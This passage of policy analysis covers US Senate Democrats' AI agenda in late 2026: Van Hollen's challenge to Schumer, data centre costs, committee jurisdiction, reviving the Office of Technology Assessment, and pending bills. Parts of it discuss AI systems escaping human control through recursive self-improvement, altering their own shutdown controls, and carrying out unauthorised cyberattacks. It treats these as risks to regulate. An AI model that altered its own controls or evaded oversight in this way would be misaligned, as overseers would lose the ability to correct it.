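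Van Hollen already had a data centre bill of his own. He told state legislators from Howard County, Maryland, about it in February, according to Citizen Portal's *Sen. Chris Van Hollen urges reforms to ICE* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting. The bill was the Power for the People Act, as listed in Quiver Quantitative's *Van Hollen and Markey Urge Hegseth to Halt Pressure on Anthropic*. He did not mention it in his letter to Hickenlooper.

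A rule on costs could make data centres pay for the lines and power stations they need, or sign long contracts so that other customers don't cover the bill if a project fails. States would have to do much of this, because they regulate retail electricity rates, while the federal government oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets. Congress could more easily enact a proposal from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) would have operators report each site's energy and water use to the state, and developers of new data centres give estimates at least 180 days before opening. It would also tie a tax break to high environmental ratings for the buildings.

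Data centres' share of an electricity bill is hard to work out. Van Hollen gave no estimate, and electricity prices also depend on fuel, weather and the age of the grid. In some places a large new customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the network. A charge set without good data might be too high or too low. Warner's reports would supply some of the missing figures.

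The second proposal was to "crack down on the proliferation of scams and fraud" that AI makes more effective. A criminal can now imitate a relative's voice by phone or write thousands of convincing personal messages at little cost. Van Hollen did not say which scams he meant or who should stop them. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would have increased fines for fraud that uses AI. Higher fines are simple to legislate but do little about criminals the police can't find. Congress could instead place duties on businesses that are easier to reach, such as requiring banks to delay suspicious transfers and companies that sell voice-cloning tools to check their customers, but honest customers would also face more delays and checks.

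Giella reported that Van Hollen also wants more transparency and oversight of how the AI sector finances itself, but did not report a specific rule. One possible concern is that AI developers, chipmakers and cloud companies invest in and buy from one another, which can make it hard to tell how much demand comes from outside customers. Lenders and pension funds could lose money if outside demand fell short. Congress could require companies to disclose these arrangements and their long-term spending commitments. Publicly traded companies already have to disclose much of this, so a new rule would add the most disclosure from private companies and private lenders.

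### The first 100 days

Van Hollen wrote that "we should work to enact basic safety measures in the first 100 days", a period that would end in mid-April 2027. He phrased this as an aim and did not commit to a deadline or say which measures counted as basic.

Some Republicans were open to regulating AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who later endorsed Schumer, had pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, told Axios that month that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me". *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) contrasts his view with that of Trump, who saw no role for Congress in setting them.

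A leader with floor time and four willing Republicans could conceivably have got a modest bill through the Senate by April. But Van Hollen used the word "enact", and enacting a bill would also require the House and Trump to agree. His statement that "one person should not have the power to stop" a bill with broad support was about Senate procedure.

The 100-day target would also encourage Congress to pass the quick parts of a framework before the slow ones are ready, an outcome the Institute for Security and Technology feared. It would do least harm to measures that need little preparation, such as reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Mandatory evaluation would take longer, because Congress could pass the requirement in 100 days but the evaluators would still need standards, staff and access to the companies.

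### A ban on recursive self-improvement, or an inquiry into one

In the passage of his letter that Bot Mutiny quotes, Van Hollen wrote that the proposed joint committee "should urgently examine whether to prohibit" recursive self-improvement. He did not commit to a ban, and he listed the subject with the committee's work rather than among the bills to pass immediately. His position was close to Hickenlooper's request to "consider" a ban. Giella reported that Van Hollen wanted legislation to prohibit recursive self-improvement, but that was a paraphrase, so the letter's wording is better evidence.

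He worried that recursive self-improvement could let capable AI systems escape human control. Developers need time to test each model before they rely on it. If AI systems designed their successors faster than people could check them, a fault in one model might pass into the next before anyone noticed. The people overseeing the research might also stop understanding it well enough to know what to check.

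By November 2026 there was evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The estimate covered well-specified tasks, which are easier for AI than open-ended ones. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called on the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They believed their companies were close to fully automating this research.

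The Institute for Progress, a policy research group, examined their argument in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. It found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automating AI R&D, but was much less certain how much this would speed up AI's capabilities or how dangerous it would be. The institute thought the government should start preparing anyway, partly because a disruptive surprise might lead to badly reasoned bans.

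To ban recursive self-improvement, lawmakers would have to define it, and the work of building a model with AI has no obvious point at which it becomes recursive. Developers might hand over the work in stages:

1. An AI system writes code for training the next model, and an engineer reads and corrects it.
2. The system also runs experiments that researchers have chosen.
3. The system chooses the experiments, and researchers review only the results.
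4. The system designs, trains and tests its successor, and people do nothing except approve the finished model.
5. The system does all of this without anyone's approval.

A ban that began at the first stage would outlaw the way leading developers already work. If it began at the fifth, a company could avoid it by having one employee press a button. The dangerous change probably happens between the third and fourth stages, as people lose the ability to follow what the system is doing, but a ban that began there would require measuring how well people understand the system.

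Sanders and Casar tried to define dangerous AI by what a system can do. Their bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. Reason objected that the ban would cover today's models, basing this on the sponsors' own statement that such models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

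This breadth could have severe consequences. Reason pointed out that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer would therefore need to know whether a coding tool was legal before opening it. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists a maximum of 20 years in prison for individuals and what it calls the "corporate death penalty" for companies.

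Casar thought his narrower "skinny bill" might win some Republican votes, but it does not solve the problem of definition. In a podcast released on 11 November, an interviewer asked him how it would work, and he referred to his longer bill with Sanders.

Khanna defined the danger by what a system does on its own. His bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity. The provision on shutdown controls is relatively easy to apply, because an auditor can check whether a model altered them and whether anyone gave permission. That provision would not cover a model that left its own controls alone and built a more capable successor. To cover that case, the bill would need to define recursive self-improvement more precisely.

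Congress could also regulate the development process instead of the model. It might require a named person to approve each major training run after reading an explanation of what had changed. It might also require the company to keep records of what the AI systems did, which auditors like those in Khanna's bill could compare with the approvals. People under commercial pressure might still approve work they barely understood, but this approach would at least permit ordinary coding help and give investigators records to examine after an accident.

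Another possibility is to require a developer to stop for review if its models improve faster than a set rate. METR's estimate is one attempt to measure that rate, but the result depends on which tasks the evaluators choose. A discovery made entirely by humans could also push a developer past the limit as easily as an automated one.

If Chinese companies continued automated research after an American ban, the United States might give up its lead and still face the danger. Banks had suggested a test in his letter to Bessent. If a policy serves American interests even when the United States adopts it alone, he argued, officials lose nothing by asking China to adopt it too. Reporting serious incidents and better securing unreleased models would probably pass this test. A ban on automated research might not, because its benefits depend much more on whether others comply and whether anyone can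 verify that they do.

These difficulties make an inquiry a reasonable first step, although Van Hollen set no date for its conclusion and AI was advancing quickly. An inquiry was also the option most likely to attract Republicans. Banks, who supported Trump's executive order on AI and cybersecurity, had urged the administration in June to account for self-improving AI in its voluntary tests, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). In August he wanted the Treasury to find out when companies expected their systems to speed up AI research substantially.

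## The dispute over which committee should handle AI

Van Hollen's proposals would have gone to at least four Senate committees: independent evaluation to Commerce, liability to Judiciary, export controls to Banking, and electricity bills largely to Energy and Natural Resources. Several Democrats wanted a new committee to look at AI as a whole. They differed over whether it should be a Senate committee or a joint committee of both chambers, and most left open whether it could approve bills.

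### The committees with a claim on AI

The Senate's rules give each standing committee a list of subjects, such as patents or banking, and AI falls under whichever subject a bill affects. Five committees have the strongest claims:

- **Commerce, Science, and Transportation** covers technology policy, communications, consumer protection and the federal standards agency that houses CAISI. Most bills on testing frontier models would go there.
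- **Judiciary** covers civil and criminal law, copyright, competition and civil liberties, and so most questions of liability.
- **Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs** covers export controls as well as banks.
- **Armed Services** covers the military's use of AI and writes the annual defence bill, to which senators often attach other measures.
- **Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs** covers civilian agencies' use of AI and much of federal cybersecurity.

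The Senate normally sends a bill to one committee, according to its main subject. Other committees can also consider it, but this usually requires unanimous consent. Senators who write a comprehensive AI bill must therefore let one committee handle matters that others consider theirs, or split the bill and risk that the parts won't fit together.

Committees can also duplicate each other's work. In one week of May 2023, a Judiciary subcommittee heard from OpenAI's chief executive and the Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on AI in government (Roll Call, 2023). Schumer tried to coordinate the committees that year. He expected each to explain how AI affected its field, and in July he predicted a package of legislation within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*.

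The committees' relative influence changes with events. At the start of 2025, Axios (2025) described the leaders of Commerce, Judiciary and Homeland Security as central to technology regulation. The Nvidia affair then made Banking more important. In early December 2026, the Banking Committee subpoenaed Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick* (Carter, 2026) reports that he had agreed to testify in public on 17 December, but only after a long argument over when and how he would appear.

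### Three ways to organise the work

On 29 September, six weeks before the leadership contest began, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI. He argued that AI was moving faster than Congress's laws and oversight structures, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

Ruben Gallego of Arizona, who later endorsed Schumer, made a more detailed request to Schumer and Thune. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* describes a committee that would start with the new Congress and have leaders from both parties and subpoena power. It would study AI's effects on matters ranging from national security to children, then recommend legislation. Gallego wrote after a researcher left Anthropic, warning of an industry-wide rush to build self-improving AI.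 He argued that Congress could act before experts agreed on how likely a disaster was.

Hickenlooper was more tentative, suggesting in his letter to the two candidates that a select committee could "complement" existing ones and keep a "constant spotlight" on AI. His office also published his partisan reason for wanting one, which was to position Democrats as the party Americans trust on the issue. That aim would be awkward for a committee that needed Republican cooperation, and Hickenlooper did not call for the committee to be bipartisan.

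Van Hollen proposed a bipartisan joint committee with the House. His reason, Giella reported, was that AI affects every standing committee in the Senate. He wanted the new committee to hear from a range of experts and develop legislation. Existing committees would keep their work and get more power to oversee the industry.

Schumer's office, by contrast, talked about preparing an agenda with the incoming committee chairs and did not mention a new committee. The table compares what each approach would require if all 100 senators voted.

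| Approach | Who would create it | Votes in the Senate | Power over bills | Earliest realistic start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select committee (Luján, Gallego, Hickenlooper) | The Senate, by resolution | 51 to adopt, but 60 to end debate if opponents filibuster | Gallego wanted recommendations; the other two did not specify | Weeks after the Senate convenes, with time to hire staff |
| Joint committee (Van Hollen) | Both chambers, by a concurrent resolution or a law | The same, plus a majority in the House; a law would also need the president's signature | It would "develop" bills, but could approve them only if its founding measure allowed it | Probably later, since both chambers must agree on its terms |
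| Standing committees (Schumer) | They already exist | The Senate only has to appoint their members | They can write and approve bills | January 2027 |

Republicans could delay any new committee, but Trump could not veto one that Congress created by resolution. A select committee would need only the Senate's approval. Van Hollen's version would take longer to negotiate but could keep the House and Senate from holding duplicate hearings. It might also help them agree early on the text of a bill, which both must pass in identical form.

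Standing committees can start quickly. The Congressional Record (2025) printed the Democrats' committee lists on 7 January 2025, four days after Congress convened. But in 2021, when the Senate was split 50–50, the parties took until February to agree on how to organise it. A 56-seat majority makes such a delay less likely.

### Why existing committees resist

Chairs of the standing committees have a reason to object to a select committee that could approve AI bills, because it would take authority over legislation from them. They also have a reason to object to one that couldn't, since it would add a stage before their committees began their own work and might waste time.

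The House had already had this dispute. Jay Obernolte, who had led its bipartisan AI task force, tried to set up an AI select committee in early 2025. He told Axios (2025) that the existing committees were pushing back, "feeling like we want to steal their jurisdiction away". He denied that this was his aim.

In the Senate, Maria Cantwell probably had the most to lose from a select committee with a broad remit, because she was in line to chair Commerce. Her framework of 7 October set out six principles for laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and other AI harms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The select committee would have dealt with the same issues. Schumer also needed the goodwill of senior senators like Cantwell during the contest, so it was risky for him to propose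 taking work away from them.

Luján and Hickenlooper, two advocates of a select committee, ranked ninth and tenth of the 13 Democrats on the 2025 list for Cantwell's committee. Luján was also the senior Democrat on its telecommunications and media subcommittee, where he helped lead a hearing on AI in communications networks. Their complaint carries some weight because both men knew the standing committee's work firsthand. But neither could expect to chair Commerce soon under the seniority custom, and a new committee might give them a larger role. Self-interest is therefore a possible motive on their side as well as Cantwell's.

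House Democrats found a way to reduce the conflict when they set up their party commission on AI. They made Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone co-chairs because of their posts as the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees, according to Rep. Lofgren's office. A Senate select committee could similarly reserve seats for the chairs of Commerce, Judiciary and Banking. The chairs would then have some control over its recommendations and less reason to ignore them, although they might be too busy to attend often.

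### Would a new committee be faster or more expert?

The Senate's record on AI suggests that committees were not the main cause of delay. After the 2024 roadmap, Schumer called the committee chairs together and urged them to approve bills and send them to the full Senate. Several did. The Commerce Committee approved the CREATE AI Act, which would have set up the National AI Research Resource, but the bill expired when that Congress ended and its sponsors had to reintroduce it.

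The same pattern continued in 2026. In September Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on a bill they had already written. On the day of Luján's announcement, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether negotiators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. A select committee might have given negotiators a regular place to meet, but it could not have given their bill floor time or made them agree.

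Van Hollen had experienced this problem himself in 2011, as one of 12 members of the Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction. Congress created the committee by law that August to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings. The law guaranteed the committee's plan a vote in both chambers, with no amendments and no filibuster, advantages that an AI committee would probably not have. The committee started within weeks, but in November its members, divided equally between the parties, announced that they had failed to agree on a plan. The deadline and special procedures had not resolved their disagreements about taxes and spending.

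A committee chair's objection weakened an earlier select committee, on climate change. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, proposed it in January 2007. John Dingell, a fellow Democrat who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, objected that it would intrude on his committee's field, and Pelosi conceded that it would have no power to write legislation. The House approved it on 8 March, nine weeks after Congress had convened. On that timetable, an AI select committee would have about five weeks, less the time needed to hire staff, to contribute to Van Hollen's 100-day target.

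The climate committee held dozens of hearings and publicized the subject, as Hickenlooper hoped an AI committee would, but the main climate bill of 2009 came from Energy and Commerce. Edward Markey, who chaired the select committee, also led the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that worked on the bill, so he could apply what he had learned. The House passed the bill, but the Senate never voted on it.

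The claim about expertise has better support in the history of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 with nine members from each chamber and the power to approve bills. The government's Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it fully informed, and the committee developed a specialist staff and great influence over nuclear policy. But critics came to regard it as a promoter of the nuclear industry that paid too little attention to safety. Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among other committees.

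An AI committee could develop the same closeness to the companies it oversees, since its members would deal with a few large developers year after year. Dividing AI among several committees is inefficient, but it makes it harder for a company to win over everyone who writes the rules. Public hearings would also help. Hickok and Rotenberg made openness their main demand of the next leader, and a select or joint committee could easily be as closed as Schumer's forums were.

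Coordinating investigations is a stronger argument for a new committee. Hendrix and Jackson sorted the technology inquiries that lawmakers were planning into ten groups, including AI companies, Nvidia and data centres. Several committees could demand the same documents from the same executives. But the Banking Committee did not need a new body to subpoena Lutnick, and regular meetings among the chairs might prevent much of the duplication.

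### Restoring the Office of Technology Assessment

Van Hollen also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that once advised Congress on science and technology. It could give committees technical help without taking bills away from them. Hickok had told a House committee in March 2023 that the government lacked the expertise to manage the changes AI was bringing.

Congress created the OTA in 1972 because members wanted technical advice that did not come from the executive branch or from companies. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, made up its governing board. Committees asked for studies, and the staff worked with outside experts to explain a technology, its likely effects and Congress's policy options, usually without recommending one. The OTA published about 750 reports and papers, on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors.

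Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. They ended the OTA's funding in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year. They argued that other agencies did similar work and that the OTA's reports often arrived too late to affect a vote. Some conservatives also thought it favoured Democrats, partly because its studies had been sceptical of President Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. Defenders replied that the OTA cost little compared with the programmes it examined and that its board gave both parties equal control.

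Two other agencies took over parts of the OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and explains policy, but does not usually run large technical studies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, began technology assessments in 2002, set up a science and technology team in 2019, and has published several studies of AI. Expanding that team would be quicker than building a new agency. If Congress revived the OTA alongside it, opponents could again object to duplication.

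Van Hollen stressed that the restored office should be independent of the executive branch. The Nvidia affair strengthened this argument because officials at the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, faced accusations of protecting Nvidia from investigation. With its own technical staff, Congress could check what the department told it. An office like the old OTA would still have no power to enter a company or demand access to an unreleased model, so it could not replace mandatory evaluation.

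Reviving the OTA would be legally simple because Congress stopped its funding but never repealed the 1972 act. Lawmakers would have to fund it in a spending bill, which would need Trump's signature, then appoint a board and hire a director and staff. The new office would also have to work faster than the old one, whose major studies often took more than a year. Developers would probably replace a frontier model before a study that long was published.

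## The vote of 1 December and the majority's plans for AI afterwards

On 1 December, Schumer received 38 votes and Van Hollen 12. Four other senators abstained or wrote in another name (Solender 2026, *Democratic leaders in Congress easily crush progressive rebellions*). Chris Murphy of Connecticut missed the vote while recovering from a stroke, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, who had just been elected governor, was also absent. Schumer would have won even if the other 18 members of the 56-member caucus had all voted for Van Hollen.

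Van Hollen still won a larger share of the vote than the opposition to Hakeem Jeffries did in the House. Jeffries won the Democratic nomination for speaker in November by 251 votes to 11, with about 4% against him. Van Hollen had the support of 22% of the 54 senators and senators-elect who took part.

### Who disclosed a vote, and why

Few members of the caucus explained their choice. *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026) quoted two who had not endorsed Van Hollen beforehand. Peter Welch of Vermont said thousands of people in his state had told him it was time for "meaningful change" and that Van Hollen had a clear vision of it. Ed Markey of Massachusetts said the caucus needed a choice of leader, "especially for our newest Senators".

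Maryland's other senator, Angela Alsobrooks, voted for Schumer. She had committed to him before Van Hollen entered the race, according to The Baltimore Focal's *Van Hollen Falls Short in Senate Leadership Bid* (2026). Jon Ossoff of Georgia said he had abstained. Juliana Stratton, the senator-elect from Illinois, wrote that she had opposed Schumer but did not say whom she had chosen. Elizabeth Warren did not tell reporters how she had voted.

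According to MPR News, six senators and senators-elect had promised Van Hollen their votes in advance: Bernie Sanders, Jeff Merkley, Elissa Slotkin, Abdul El-Sayed, Peggy Flanagan and Troy Jackson. If they kept their word and Van Hollen voted for himself, those seven votes and the two disclosed later account for nine of his 12. Even if the other three all came from newcomers, he won at most six of the 13 newcomers' votes. Seven newcomers had endorsed him or turned away from Schumer by mid-November, so at least one of them did not vote for him.

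### How much AI counted

Welch, Markey and Alsobrooks did not mention AI in the reasons they gave. Welch listed affordability and opposition to the Trump administration as matters the Senate should take up next. Markey wanted to hold the administration accountable and deliver a "bold, progressive agenda", which could include AI.

Reporters also gave other explanations for the result. According to MPR News, Schumer's allies relied on the midterm victory and his experience, as they had throughout the contest. A top concern for some discontented senators was that they had few chances of advancement while he stayed in office. Others wanted a younger and more dynamic spokesman.

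Todd Eberly, a political scientist at St. Mary's College of Maryland, told The Baltimore Focal that a party does not remove its leader after winning its largest Senate majority in decades. Schumer had made mistakes that year, though. He had recruited Governor Janet Mills for the Senate race in Maine, but she ended her campaign in April for lack of money. In Michigan he had backed Haley Stevens against El-Sayed, the eventual winner.

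*Van Hollen makes final pitch as Democrats vote on majority leader* (Stevenson, 2026) describes a video Van Hollen posted the day before the vote, in which he concentrated on subjects other than AI. He proposed that the newcomers elect one of their own to the party's leadership, an offer aimed at senators who felt shut out. He also repeated his criticism of the Senate's rules and said Democrats would have to reconsider the filibuster to act on voting rights, political corruption and money in politics. A leader with less power to block bills could have helped AI legislation, but Van Hollen did not use AI as his example in the video, although he had done so on 19 November.

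Senators' positions on AI suggest that it played a slightly larger role. Three of Van Hollen's six public supporters wanted to go further on AI than he did. El-Sayed had called for a pause in AI development in September (Common Dreams, *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*, 2026). Sanders had a bill for such a pause, and Slotkin proposed one of her own six days after the leadership vote.

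But these senators had other reasons to support Van Hollen. He had backed El-Sayed in the Michigan race while Schumer backed El-Sayed's opponent, which is probably enough to explain El-Sayed's endorsement. Several senators active on AI chose Schumer. Ruben Gallego, who had asked for a select committee on AI, and Richard Blumenthal, who had written an AI bill with Josh Hawley, had both endorsed Schumer by 17 November. A senator worried about AI could reasonably have voted for either candidate.

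The secret ballot makes a more exact answer impossible. Nobody knows how many senators privately favoured Van Hollen before he published his AI plan, so nobody can tell whether the plan gained him votes. Some of the senators who have stayed silent might have chosen him because of it. Even the disclosed votes are known only from the senators' own statements. Senators will never have to vote publicly on their leader, whereas House members will have to announce their choice of speaker aloud in a televised session on 3 January. "They'll have to take a position," Ro Khanna told Solender about the Democrats who had voted against Jeffries and not admitted it.

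### What the candidates and their critics said

Schumer and Van Hollen appeared together before reporters after the vote. Schumer said that unity was "key to an effective response" to Trump and that Democrats already had it, ABC News reported. Van Hollen congratulated him and promised to work for "a populist agenda". Asked about his earlier attacks on the status quo, Van Hollen said the caucus agreed that it had to change how the Capitol does business. He said people would see the changes "implemented going forward" but did not specify them.

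In a written statement, Van Hollen called the election a demand to "unrig an economic system stacked against working people" and end political corruption. The passages that The Baltimore Focal and ABC News quoted, like his press conference remarks, were about the economy and the party and did not mention AI.

Progressive groups were less conciliatory. They had campaigned for a change of leader, and their supporters had made thousands of calls to Senate offices. Ezra Levin, a co-founder of the group Indivisible, said Senate Democrats were "more beholden to donors, consultants, outdated thinking, and unpopular interest groups" than to their voters. CASA in Action, which had praised Van Hollen's work for immigrant families, said the voters' mandate for change remained the same.

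Trump told reporters that Schumer "deserves it". The previous week he had written that it would be "very hard" to work with him.

### Schumer's opening agenda

On 6 December Schumer announced that he would retire from the Senate when his term ends in two years. The next day he set out his plans for those years in an Associated Press interview, *Schumer tells AP Democratic majority will start with bills on stock trading* (2026). He divided the party's bills into three groups and put AI in the second.

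| Group | Why Schumer put bills there | Bills he mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| First | They are simple to draft and Democrats can get them done | A ban on stock trading by government officials; restored tax credits for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act; repeal of Trump's tariff increases; a higher minimum wage; possibly protection for immigrants brought to the country illegally as children |
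| "Medium-term" | They need more time in committee | Stricter guardrails on AI; wider Medicaid coverage for children and Medicare coverage for the elderly; possibly the break-up of monopolies, particularly in food |
| Long-term | Democrats should have them ready in case they gain more seats in 2028 | Immigration; campaign finance; the tax code |

Schumer gave no date for the AI legislation and did not describe the guardrails. His office had been less cautious on 23 November, when a spokesperson promised to make AI "a top priority" and to "hit the ground running" in January. The two statements are compatible if committees begin work in January and the leader schedules a bill some months later. They are harder to reconcile with Van Hollen's aim of enacting basic safety measures in the first 100 days. In the letter Giella reported, Van Hollen wanted "enforceable guardrails today" and a longer-term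 framework afterwards.

Schumer's reason for the delay is persuasive for some AI bills, because lawmakers have not settled how mandatory evaluation would work or what should happen to state laws. It is less persuasive for bills that senators have already written. The Future of AI Innovation Act had gone through committee in 2024, and Hawley and Blumenthal were asking for a vote on their bill in September. A majority leader who wanted an early result on AI could have put either bill in the first group.

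The first group is not obviously easier to pass, either. Democrats will need four Republican votes to end debate on most of these bills, and Trump is unlikely to sign a repeal of his own tariffs. Schumer seems to have chosen the first bills largely to match the party's campaign. He said the party's message about "costs, chaos and corruption" had worked and that "we're doing things that relate to that". Data centres' effect on electricity bills would fit this message, and he had called it a priority on 5 November, but the Associated Press did not list it among the subjects of the first bills.

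One bill in the first group, a ban on stock trading by officials, might still affect how Washington deals with the AI industry. After Trump helped Jensen Huang regain his post at Nvidia, Gallego wanted Congress to find out what stock positions people had taken before the announcement. Representative Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, objected that a president who has invested in a company should have no part in its board's decisions. The ban could address the possible conflict of interest, depending on whom it covered, but it would not put any duties on AI developers.

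Schumer wrote the first draft of the agenda after meeting every newcomer and talking to current Democratic senators during his campaign. He called the result "economic populism, but with a middle American flavor". Senators had unusual bargaining power in those weeks because he wanted their votes. If many of them had made early AI legislation a condition of their support, AI would probably have been in the first group.

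Schumer's retirement limits how long he can put off AI legislation. The Congress that convenes in January 2027 will be his last as leader, and its second year, 2028, is a presidential election year. None of the bills based on his AI roadmap passed in 2024, the last presidential election year.

### What became of Van Hollen's proposals

In the week after the vote, Schumer apparently did not publicly commit to any specific part of Van Hollen's AI plan or announce a role for him on AI. He adopted the general aim of stricter guardrails, but he had supported guardrails before Van Hollen ran. He also kept his own method of having the committees prepare the legislation.

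The procedural changes were just as uncertain. Schumer told the Associated Press that Democrats would try to pass every bill "with or without the Republicans", but he has not said whether he would support changing the filibuster. He led a failed attempt to abolish it for some legislation while Joe Biden was president. Many Democrats have since become uneasy about doing so because they used the filibuster to block much of Trump's programme over the past two years.

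Van Hollen has some influence of his own as a senior member of the Appropriations Committee, where he can argue for money to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment. The committee also helps decide how much the Commerce Department can spend on testing AI models. A spending bill could pay for the staff and methods that a later law would need, though it would not make those tests compulsory.

On 7 December, Slotkin joined Van Hollen in calling for a joint committee. She proposed that it be bipartisan and have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry" (Slotkin 2026). A committee cannot pass laws itself, so she presumably meant the power to approve bills and send them to the floor. Van Hollen had left open whether his committee would have that power. Slotkin's version would be stronger, but the chairs of Commerce and other standing committees would have more reason to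 resist it.

### Measures in motion

The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that Democrats argue the rapid development of AI demands action, and gives unauthorised cyberattacks by AI systems as one cause of concern. Their plans were at different stages in early December. Any bill not enacted by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

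| Measure | Sponsors or leaders | Stage in early December 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bills on independent testing and liability | Lori Trahan | Planned for the new Congress | Trump's opposition to mandatory rules |
| AI framework from the House Democrats' commission | Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer | Due by the end of 2026 | Disagreement over preemption; Trump's opposition |
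| Export controls on chipmaking equipment, in the annual defence bill | Schumer, Andy Kim, Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch | In a package of amendments that Senate Republicans had agreed to | Objections from the Dutch government and industry; a possible veto |
| Investigations of Nvidia and the Commerce Department | Warren, Kim, Jeffries and others in both parties | Hearings under way; Democrats take over the committees in January | Disputes with officials over testimony and documents |
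| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Greg Casar | Introduced in September | The breadth of the ban; fear of losing ground to China |
| Pause on advanced models, new data centres and chip sales to China | Slotkin | Announced on 7 December | Trump's support for data centres; doubts about the legal basis for a pause |
| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran | Its founders were setting it up | It has no power over legislation |
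| A single bill on data centres | Greg Landsman | Planned for the new Congress | States regulate most retail electricity rates |

Claims Journal reported on Trahan's House bills on testing and liability in the week of the election. The bills are closer to what most Democrats say they want than the bipartisan draft that divided the party in June. Her testing bill resembles Van Hollen's proposal for independent evaluation.

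Jeffries will be able to choose between her plan and the commission's framework, or combine them. If Democrats agree, he should easily have the votes to pass one. A House bill needs 218 votes when all members take part, and 262 Democrats voted on his nomination, although a few may have been territorial delegates, who cannot vote on final passage. To override a veto, the House would need 290 votes, including at least 26 Republicans. The commission's preemption policy could help or hurt an override attempt, because preemption attracts Republicans but divides Democrats.

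Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, is working on the narrower subject of data centres. Broadband Breakfast, which carried the Associated Press' story, reported on 3 December that he wanted one large bill to cover their electricity costs, water use and secrecy. Separate bills would give Republicans more chances to support a part they like, but a combined bill would need floor time only once.

The provisions on chipmaking equipment have the best chance of becoming law soon, because they have Republican sponsors and are part of the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. The House and Senate still have to agree on a text. Jeffries also discussed export control legislation in the defence bill when he responded to Huang's return to Nvidia on 23 November, according to Hendrix and Jackson, so the leaders of both Democratic caucuses were paying attention to it.

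Huang gave supporters of tighter controls more evidence on 3 December, when he acknowledged at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. The defence provisions concern the machines that make chips, so they could slow China's own production but would not stop smugglers from reselling finished Nvidia chips.

Trump could veto the defence bill, since his administration has defended its own policy on chip sales. But he would have to reject the whole bill to stop these provisions, and some members of Congress believed chip controls could attract enough votes to override him. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance specialist, told Newsweek that Congress was more likely to strengthen export controls and product liability than to order an industry-wide pause. Support for the defence provisions fits her prediction about exports.

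Schumer said on 23 November that Democrats would "wield their full power" to investigate wrongdoing by the administration, Huang and other Nvidia executives. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Kim wanted a classified briefing for senators and sworn testimony from Huang, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

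Republicans began some of this work before the change of majority. Three House committees arranged to interview Huang on 1 December, the day of the leadership vote, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the day after. The Republican chairmen Rick Crawford, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar said Nvidia's own inquiry and Huang's reinstatement did not remove the threats to national security. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked who in the government had advised the board. Democrats will take over these inquiries in January, but officials can contest demands for documents or testimony.

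These inquiries will probably reveal more about exports and political favours than about the safety of frontier models, because a committee examining Nvidia has little reason to ask how OpenAI or Anthropic tests an unreleased system. Lawmakers also plan to investigate AI companies themselves, and those hearings could provide evidence for a law on independent evaluation.

Sanders has the most complete proposal for a pause, the bill he unveiled on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In a Senate speech in early December, he called AI a national emergency, a declaration that has no legal effect when a senator makes it, and repeated his demands for a pause and a ban. He told CNN that senators were "beginning to wake up" but questioned whether they would do so fast enough.

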